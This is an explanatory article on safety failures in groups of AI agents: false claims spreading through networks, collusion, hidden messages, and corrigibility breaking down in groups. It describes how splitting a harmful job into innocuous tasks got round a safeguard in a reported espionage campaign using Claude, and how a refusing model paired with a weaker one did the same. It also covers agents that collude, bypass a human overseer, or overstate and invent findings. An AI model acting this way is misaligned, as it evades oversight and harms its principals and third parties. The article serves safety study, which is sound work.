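# Information spread, collusion and hidden messages among AI agents

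## Why can a group of AI agents be unsafe when each agent is safe alone?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps. Companies now run agents in groups, where one agent plans, others write code or search for information, and all of them exchange text, files and instructions. This exchange creates three risks: false claims and harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent, agents can cooperate against the people they serve, and agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A developer can test every agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still release a group that fails in one of these ways.

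### Agents, principals and monitors

Suppose a software company has four agents work on a payment page for its website. A planner splits the job between two coders, and a reviewer approves the finished code or sends it back. The company is the agents' principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The four agents form a multi-agent system, a group of agents that exchange messages or share an environment.

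The topology of the system is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Here the planner writes to both coders, the coders write to the reviewer, and the reviewer reports to the planner. The coders can't message each other directly, but they share a code repository where each can read the other's comments and file names, so the topology as designed may omit a route that exists in practice. A monitor is a person or program that reads the agents' messages or actions to catch harmful behaviour. The reviewer only checks whether code works, so to have a monitor, the company would need to add one or widen the reviewer's instructions.

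An agent can have more than one principal, meaning a party with a claim on its behaviour. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user. Their interests may conflict. For example, a company may want its payment page finished by Friday, while its customers want their card details kept safe.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

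In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures in groups of AI agents by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act together. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works if everyone follows it. In the software company, two coders who store dates in different formats would fail in the same way.

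In a conflict, agents with different but overlapping objectives reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for others. Hammond and colleagues cite a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms their principals or third parties. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense. Among the four agents, a coder and the reviewer would collude if the reviewer approved poor code so that both could report the job as finished. Collusion can be tacit, meaning the parties reach it without an explicit agreement or message. Hammond and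 colleagues warn that explicit and tacit collusion may become harder to tell apart for AI, because two agents can coordinate through a common cause, such as shared training.

More capable agents should miscoordinate less, since they can communicate and reason better and so agree on a plan. Conflict and collusion arise from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make both worse.

The same report lists seven risk factors behind such failures: network effects, information asymmetries, multi-agent security, selection pressures, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only in the group), destabilising dynamics, and problems of commitment and trust. Network effects matter most for information spread, because the connections between agents determine how far an error travels. Information asymmetries also matter, since an agent that lacks the facts cannot check a claim. Multi-agent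 security is the main factor in covert communication, and in the report it includes attacks that pass between agents and threats that observers cannot detect. Selection pressures contribute to collusion because a market or training process that rewards profit may also reward agents that keep prices high.

### A harmful job in harmless parts

A group of AI agents may be unsafe even when each agent is safe alone, because a safeguard inside one agent can check only what that agent receives. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

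The operators ran instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a group. Their system split the campaign into small technical tasks and gave each one to a sub-agent, an agent that handles part of a larger job. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents lacked the wider context that would have revealed its purpose. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from gathering information to breaking in.

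For the payment page, one coder writes a routine that collects what customers type into a form, and the other writes a routine that sends a file to an outside address. Both kinds of routine are common, so neither coder has grounds to refuse. Together, the routines could send customers' card details to a stranger. A reviewer who reads both routines can notice this, but two reviewers who each read only one probably cannot.

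The operators of GTG-1002 lied to Claude as well as splitting up the job, so the case doesn't show the effect of job-splitting alone. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and nobody knows how far the campaign would have got without that story. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign's sustained activity, a feature that no single task had, eventually led to its detection.

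A controlled experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), which Hammond and colleagues summarise, better isolates the effect of combining models. The experimenters paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer restraints, and gave each the parts of a task that it could and would do. On one harmful programming task, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The capable model supplied the skill and the weaker one supplied the willingness. Both models are now old, but this logic does not depend on their age.

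Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems cooperate, describes such cases as failures of safety to compose (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026). A group may lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has. Anderson draws the same lesson from a July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI coordinated through unintended channels during an attack on the company Hugging Face. Yet as of August 2026, developers' published safety documents contained very few tests of agents in groups. Apart from some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, Anderson found only a simulated business competition.

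It is debatable how much of this is a new kind of danger. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". GTG-1002 fits that description, since the harm was ordinary espionage and dividing the work weakened a safeguard against it. Groups can also be safer than their members, as when a reviewer catches a coder's mistake. Testing agents individually cannot show whether a given system is more or less safe than its members.

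### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

In the espionage case, the harmful purpose came from humans, but a mathematical result shows that a group can escape human control even when nobody involved wants to cause harm.

The result concerns corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it allows human oversight and lets people modify it or shut it down. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive agent, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Some definitions are stricter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a 2015 account in which Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to avoid deception and to repair safety measures that break.

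*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) builds on a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that model, an agent can take one action, which would give both the agent and a human a payoff of *u*. The agent doesn't know *u* and has only a probability distribution over its possible values. It can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off, which gives a payoff of 0. Here "corrigible" means only that the agent's expected payoff from waiting is at least as high as from acting at once or switching off.

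If the human always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting at once or switching off, so an agent that is unsure whether its action is good has a reason to defer. For example, an action might be equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once and switching off are then both worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human permits the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad.

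The model accounts for overseers' mistakes with a number β, which is larger the more the human errs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent whose belief about *u* is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ² is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent then does better to act without asking if it expects more than 0.5 from its action, and to switch off if it expects less than −0.5.

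Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each agent's belief about its own campaign has a mean of 0.48, just inside the limit, and its belief about the other campaign has a mean of −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split one budget, and the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table shows each agent's expected payoff, calculated from its own beliefs, with agent 1's first.

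| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent expects a higher payoff from waiting (0.49) than from acting (0.48), so each is corrigible alone. When both are on and waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.10 from acting and only 0.03 from waiting, so it acts too. Neither can then gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which the agents do not choose at random. Both agents bypass the manager, although each estimates that it would have done better if both had waited.

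This happens because an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run the other campaign alone, which the agent believes would be harmful, whereas acting first removes that option.

Agrawal and colleagues also find that the problem disappears when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's share then cancels out of every comparison, and a group is corrigible exactly when each member is. Otherwise, the relevant quantity is an agent's marginal contribution, meaning the joint value minus what the other agent would have achieved alone. In the advertising case, agent 1's marginal contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is well above the limit for that variance, which is 0.16. Two coders come close to the additive case if they work on unrelated programs, but not if their changes affect each other.

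The example is fragile, because each agent is corrigible alone by a margin of only 0.01. An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* has a more robust example, though it falls outside the paper's main framework. Two nations' cyber-defence agents each get 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting. If each agent expects the other to act, both will act, because acting then gives 3 and waiting gives 2, and they end up with the worse result.

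The proof shows that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible as a group. It gives no estimate of how often deployed agents will behave this way. The model has one human and, in the main analysis, two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and hold fixed beliefs. Communication could help the agents agree to wait, but it could also let them mislead each other. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure across several other rules for combining values, which suggests that the additive case is the exception. Experiments are needed to test whether language-model agents weigh payoffs as the model assumes.

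### How courses teach the subject

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* is an eight-week course that takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week. In the first unit, *What is Cooperative AI?*, students explain why alignment, the match between an agent's behaviour and its principal's wishes, may not be enough when several agents interact. Later units cover game theory, the design of cooperative agents, and norms, reputation and punishment. To study networks, students use Nicky Case's interactive on the wisdom and madness of crowds, which predates the incidents of 2026. The closing exercise uses the foundation's 2025 call for grant applications.

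The foundation also provided a version of the curriculum for an online course run by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. In January 2026, the resources for the course's sixth unit, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, included "Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents", a 2024 paper on hidden messages. A review of algorithmic collusion was optional reading. Both were published before the 2026 incidents.

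Students in Princeton's COS 598A, *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025), chose papers to debate. For the session on multi-agent systems, they could choose from the report by Hammond and colleagues and several studies of how agents develop their own languages. "Prompt Infection", on instructions that copy themselves between agents, was listed seven weeks earlier in the course, under robustness. The autumn 2024 schedule for Stanford's CS120 had no session on multi-agent safety. The closest topic was how to supervise advanced AI, in the last lecture.

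Only the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) began after the July incident. This graduate course runs in Toronto from September to December. Week 7 covers repeated games, bargaining, commitment and collusion. Attacks on agents come in week 4 and corrigibility in week 10. The suggested readings include Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which also predates the incidents.

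### What connects spread, collusion and hidden messages

These courses tend to teach the three subjects in different weeks, but all three involve a channel, which is any route by which one agent's output reaches another. A false claim by one coder can spread to the other only through a message, the planner or a shared file, so changing the topology changes where the claim can go.

Agents need an incentive to collude, and usually a way to communicate. For example, an agent that reviews code must have something to gain from approving bad code, and the agent that wrote it will often need some way to propose or signal the arrangement. Tacit collusion is the exception, because agents may coordinate just by watching each other's public behaviour, as sellers do by watching each other's prices.

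Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking one, which conceals the existence of a secret channel. A monitor could read every comment that the coder sends to the reviewer and find only remarks about code, even though the comments also carried hidden messages.

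## How does a false claim spread through a group of agents?

A false claim spreads when one agent states it, other agents rely on it, and someone takes the repetition as confirmation. None of the agents needs to lie. Suppose one of the coders working on the payment page writes in a shared file that the payment service expects amounts in euros, when it expects cents. The second coder reads the file and writes the refund routine to match, and the planner copies the claim into the project notes. The reviewer sees that the file, the routine and the notes agree and approves the page, which then charges 50 cents to a customer who owes 50 euros.

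*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same steps: agents use their peers' output as premises, repetition reinforces the claim, and agents store unverified claims and reuse them. Stored claims are harder to question because they often lack their history. The planner's note, for example, doesn't record that the claim came from one coder who never checked it. Instructions can travel along the same routes, and some include a command to pass them on, but a false claim can spread without one.

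### Repetition that looks like confirmation

Suppose the reviewer starts by thinking the claim about euros is as likely to be true as false, and that a coder is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One statement should raise the reviewer's probability to 75%. Three independent statements would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and raise the probability to 96%. But the second coder and the planner only repeated the first coder, so their statements add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 75%.

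In simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a reader that treated all reports as independent became more overconfident with each extra report from a single source, while a reader that allowed for the shared source stayed close to the right level of confidence. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call correlation neglect. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites the human research as a reason to tell language models to count each source once.

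This may be hard for agents, since they usually rephrase what they pass on. Their reports can also depend on each other even when no agent has copied anything. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model, a document collection or a search tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from three messages. An outside check doesn't always help. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting, and still did so when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

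*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that grew more confident in a false claim despite weak support for it. The seven agents discussed whether spiders approach people. At first four said no and three said yes, all with stated confidence between 55% and 63%. Over the next rounds they repeatedly encountered the plausible but poorly supported explanation that spiders move towards the nearest cover. By the third round the group had settled on the wrong answer. One agent had gone from 63% confidence that spiders avoid people to 80% confidence that they approach them.

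Agents can herd without exchanging arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 13 models choose four of 48 newly generated songs, read their lyrics, and recommend any they liked. Some agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and others did not. When agents saw the counts, the choices of the first 30 usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when the songs appeared in random order, and of all 13 when the most recommended songs came first.

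The experiment copied a 2006 study of human listeners. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, the counts shifted the models' choices about nine times as far as people's when songs appeared in random order, and four times as far when songs were ordered by popularity. Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is rough because the people heard music and the models read lyrics. There is also no correct choice of song, so the study measures herding rather than error.

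### A network model of spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a false claim through a group of agents much as epidemiologists model an infection. Each agent is a node in a network. The number aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes, and 0 if it doesn't. These numbers form the adjacency matrix A, a table of who reads whom.

An agent adopts the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. Let sⱼ be the probability that agent j currently holds the claim, and let b be the probability that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round. A reader escapes only if every agent it reads fails to pass the claim on. If these attempts are independent, agent i adopts the claim with probability

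1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − b·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ)

where ∏ⱼ means that the terms for all agents j are multiplied together. For example, let b be 0.5. If one coder holds the claim about euros, the reviewer adopts it with probability 0.5. If both coders hold it, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Agents can also drop a claim, for instance after checking it. Let r be the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. The probability that agent i holds the claim in the next round is then

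sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − r)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − b·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that has just adopted it.

At the start, hardly any agent holds the claim, so every s is small. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is then close to 1, and the expression in square brackets is close to b times the sum of aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t) over all j. This leaves

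s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − r)·I + b·A]·s(t)

where s is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. In the long run, repeated multiplication by this matrix changes the probabilities by a factor of 1 − r + b·ρ(A) per round. The claim therefore grows from a small start if b·ρ(A) > r. Xie and colleagues reach the same condition, with β in place of b and δ in place of r.

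The spectral radius of the network, ρ(A), measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies as the routes get longer. If five agents all read each other, every route can continue in four ways at each step, so ρ is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a hub, a route can continue in four ways from the hub but in only one way from a worker. The number of routes then grows fourfold every two steps, or twofold per step on average, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so ρ is 0.

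Suppose agents drop the claim with probability r = 0.3 per round. The table gives the value of b above which the claim grows, and the long-run growth factor when b is 0.1.

| Five agents | ρ(A) | Claim grows if b is above | Growth factor per round at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 4 | 0.075 | 1.1 |
| Two-way hub and four workers | 2 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| One-way chain | 0 | No value | 0.7 |

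At b = 0.1, the same agents would spread a claim in the fully connected group and gradually lose it in the group with a hub. In the fully connected group, the full equation settles at a point where each agent holds the claim about 22% of the time, so a claim can spread without every agent ending up holding it.

A false claim can reach the end of a chain of agents even if no cascade can sustain itself there. If each agent writes once and passes the claim on with probability 0.8, the claim survives four hops with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In many pipelines the last agent writes the final product, so a claim that gets through the chain once can do harm.

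To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in groups of five agents and tracked which agents repeated it over five rounds. The model's fitted curves came close to the observed data. In the fully connected group, the best fit was b = 0.37 and r = 0.025, so b·ρ(A) was 1.48, about 60 times r. But a codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to correct it. Fits to records of deliberate attacks also gave low values of r, between 0 and 0.10, compared with 0.3 in the example above.

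A good fit is weak evidence for the model, because the model had two adjustable numbers and only four points to predict on each curve. The model also keeps b and r constant, although a reviewer probably checks claims more carefully than a coder does. Xie and colleagues treat the growth condition as a rule of thumb, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

### A planted error in six agent frameworks

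Xie and colleagues also tested six software frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. They gave the first agent instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

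The error's speed depended on how the agents were connected. In chains it advanced one agent at a time, and in groups with a hub it spread to the workers once the hub had adopted it. Where all agents shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three messages. The growth condition is a poor guide to short pipelines. The two chains, LangChain and MetaGPT, had a spectral radius of 0 and so could not sustain a cascade, but the error still reached nearly every agent in a single pass.

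These figures probably overstate the danger of an ordinary mistake, because agents tend to trust their own instructions. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues sent false claims as ordinary messages. A bare claim corrupted the final product in fewer than 12% of tasks in almost every setting, but in 46.7% in one. A claim made to look official did so in 85 to 100% of tasks in five of the frameworks and in 32 to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how credible the claim looked. In the model, a more credible claim has a higher b and probably a lower r.

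How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a hub, an error planted in the hub reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it had to pass through the hub first. In the software company, the planner's mistakes would therefore be more dangerous than a coder's, unless the coders share a file that bypasses the planner.

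A late correction leaves more work to repair. Once the refund routine, the tests and the customer emails are all written for euros, correcting the shared file no longer fixes the payment page. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at step 2, the group had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on it. The average was 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This increase doesn't show that agents become more stubborn, because the measure would rise with almost any delay.

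### Do more connections make errors worse?

A link between agents that can carry an error can also carry a correction. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects. They connected six GPT-3.5 agents, each with a different role, and gave them multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They used 500 questions that the group had answered correctly and 500 that it had answered wrongly.

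For the questions answered correctly, the researchers forced one agent to give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's final answer changed. They began with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain remained. The wrong answer had up to 19% less influence in the chain than in the fully connected network. For the questions answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer and added links to a chain. The right answer had 10.5% more influence in the fully connected network than in the chain. Groups with an intermediate number of links answered most accurately.

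The measure of influence gives less weight to agents with many links, so the raw difference between sparse and dense networks was probably larger than these percentages. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may judge their peers' answers better. The trade-off should remain as long as agents sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes learn from right ones.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a network can satisfy both needs. In its example, each of 32 agents takes a majority vote over its own view and its neighbours' views. If each view is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time.

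Suppose that a false claim has an average of 0.12 chances to cross each link before the agent holding it corrects itself, and that a neighbour adopts the claim one time in three. An agent then passes the error to 0.04 others per link. With 25 links, that averages one other agent, which is enough to sustain the error. Networks in which every agent has 16 to 24 links are therefore both accurate and resistant to cascades. If neighbours adopt the claim two times in three, the limit drops from 25 links to 12.5, and no network meets both requirements.

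The calculation above assumes that adding a link leaves the others as strong as before, as in a group chat, where a message reaches ten readers as easily as two. If each agent instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its recipients, every added link weakens the rest. Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold for early spread then doesn't depend on the number of links.

They also ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and one agent spread a false answer. With two neighbours per agent, an average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the false answer directly from the agent spreading it. With four neighbours the average was 1.33, and with five it was 1.67. In 12 of the tasks, which ran until the spread stopped, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network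 and 33% in the two denser ones.

The experiment's setup largely determined this outcome. The false report had a stated reliability of 0.80, and the model always followed the source with the higher number. Two of the six private sources had lower reliability than the false report, so a third of exposed agents adopted it in every network. More links simply exposed more agents. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as described, but not how readily agents believe false claims when nobody labels the sources' reliability.

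*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) used a more natural task. Six agents based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds and read their neighbours' answers between rounds. With an attacker present, the rate of false claims rose from the first round to the last by a factor of 1.18 in a ring, 1.37 in a fully connected network and 1.45 in a network with a few highly connected hubs.

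This order does not match the simple network model, which predicts that the fully connected network would be the worst because no network of six agents has a larger spectral radius. Hubs may have mattered more because of where the false claims entered, which would match the LangGraph and CrewAI results. The numbers may also be unreliable, since some of Jamshidi's tables are inconsistent. For example, accuracy under a coordinated attack by two agents, without a defence, is 0.903 in one table and 0.817 in another.

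In all these studies, a sparse network slows the spread of an error. They are much weaker evidence for any particular number of links, because the best number depends on how often agents are right, how readily they adopt claims and how often they check them.

### When discussion corrects errors

In Jamshidi's runs without an attacker, the rate of false claims fell to 94% of its starting level. Developers often have agents debate, hoping they will notice each other's mistakes. But a group can resist an error without any discussion if its informed members outvote the misinformed one.

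In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on questions about everyday reasoning, general knowledge and moral judgement. Some agents read a false passage that supported a wrong answer, but none were told to deceive. A single agent's accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points after it read a relevant false passage. An irrelevant passage usually lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, so the damage came from the false content rather than the extra text.

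The researchers then compared debates among three agents to a majority vote over three separate answers. Both groups had the same number of misinformed members, so the difference measures the effect of discussion. The debates used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, and these were more harmful than average.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the plain vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents who would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate that ended in a vote was up to 24 points better than the plain vote. GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS did better with debate on every task. Llama-3.3 did better on only some tasks, and did worse than the plain vote on everyday reasoning.

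Discussion can help a misinformed majority because reading a false passage doesn't always convince an agent. When only one agent had read the passage, it gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30 to 64% of debates. So even when every agent in a group has read the passage, there will often be one who doubts it, and debate lets that agent explain why. Fully misinformed groups recovered only partially, still ending 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

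Misinformed agents had more influence than uninformed ones because they disagreed with the others more often, and because of the speaking order. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it switched to that agent's answer no more often than it did when disagreeing with an uninformed peer. Others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

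What the agents say to each other also seems to matter. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open-weight models. Each model answered questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and then answered again. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were split, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

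Becker and colleagues found the reverse on everyday reasoning. Giving a true passage to one agent in three produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, whereas giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25 to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three. One likely reason is that the peers in Qu and colleagues' study stated answers without explanation. A bare answer can make a model doubt itself, but it gives little help with a question the model couldn't solve. The questions that models first got wrong were also probably harder.

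Discussion therefore seems most likely to correct an error when at least one agent has a good reason for the right answer and the others can assess that reason. In the payment example, the second coder could resolve the disagreement by quoting the payment service's documentation. If the coder only said "I think it's cents", the planner would just have two conflicting opinions to choose between.

### Why agents accept false claims

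Agents usually learn to be helpful to whoever writes to them, and they have little experience with people or programs that try to exploit them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well Claude models cope with a source that lies. In each run, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It could not see the world it was deciding about, so it relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

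The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar by comparing them. If one scout said a road was fast and two others said it was slow, the listener had reason to distrust the first scout from then on. Anthropic compared the models with two baselines, a rule of trusting every report and a rule of ignoring the liar as soon as contradictions exposed it. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule of ignoring the liar.

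According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't always evidence, but the models often failed to act on this without a prompt. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) links such behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. As more agents agree, the pressure on the rest to agree grows, even if none of them was confident at the start.

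Agents accept some claims more readily than others. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve a set of tasks followed a wrong group 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in a classic 1950s experiment. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it, where it tended to be least able to check the answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* adds that a model adopts an outside error more often if it already finds that error plausible. A test that plants an arbitrary wrong answer may therefore underestimate the risk.

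### When the group ignores the one agent who knows

A group can also go wrong by believing too little. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces to work by Stasser and Titus. The group must choose between options, but each member has only some of the facts. The facts they all have favour a wrong option, and only individual members have the facts that would correct the mistake.

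*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests language models on a strict version of the task. Every agent gets the shared facts and one private fact. The shared facts plus any single private fact favour the wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the agents combine all their private facts. Suppose four agents must choose a supplier. All four know that supplier A is cheaper and faster. One also knows that A has lost its licence in one country, and each of the others knows of a similar problem in another country. Each problem looks minor alone, but the four together rule A out.

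Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on two-option hidden-profile tasks about hiring, investment and buying property. Across 400 runs per model, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of cases for groups of Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17 to 36% for groups of the other models, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could do the reasoning. The groups failed to bring the facts together or to give them enough weight.

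Human groups fail at these tasks in similar ways. Members talk mostly about what everyone already knows, and someone who alone knows a fact may not mention it, or may not press the point once the others agree. The same habit helps a false claim spread. If the reviewer of the payment page remembers that the service uses cents but sees that everyone else has written euros, they may assume that the others know better.

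### Copies of the same model make the same mistakes

Many groups consist of copies of one model, and Anthropic found that such copies often make nearly identical choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures.

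Agents that make similar choices can overload a shared system. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Many chose to send requests automatically about 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent's choice might have worked if the others had chosen differently.

Similar agents tend to accept or reject the same false claims, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose four agents read the same false claim, and each would adopt it with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all four adopt it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If they are so alike that they always decide the same way, the chance is 30%. An average of 1.2 agents adopt the claim in both cases, but when the identical agents adopt it, nobody in the group is left to object.

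Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different instructions, histories and underlying models. A company that runs many copies with the same instructions would lose much of the protection that this variation provides.

### Why more scepticism alone isn't enough

As Anthropic argues, making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one failure and worsen another. The lying scout succeeds when the listener trusts too much, but the hidden-profile task requires agents to believe a single colleague over an apparent consensus. If an agent gave less weight to every unsupported report, it would lose less to the liar but be more likely to dismiss the colleague with the decisive fact. Making agents more trusting would have the opposite effect.

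A general level of scepticism cannot distinguish these two cases. The lying scout repeatedly contradicts facts that other scouts have observed, while the colleague in the hidden-profile task adds a fact that the others could not observe. An agent could therefore check whether a report conflicts with the evidence or only with the group's conclusion, and whether the source has been right before. Human institutions draw similar distinctions. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which give less weight to testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still protect a lone witness.

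Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when every agent had read a false passage and the group voted. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. This is weaker evidence for scepticism in general, because the warning concerned one identified source and agents could often compare the passage with what they already knew. In a hidden-profile task, the other agents have no independent knowledge of a fact that only one agent holds.

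A model can be more sceptical than others without being less open to what other agents report. Among the models Anthropic tested, Mythos 5 did best on the hidden-profile task and was also among the hardest to mislead with false reports, which suggests that it was better at judging when to trust a report.

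## Can instructions and goals spread from agent to agent?

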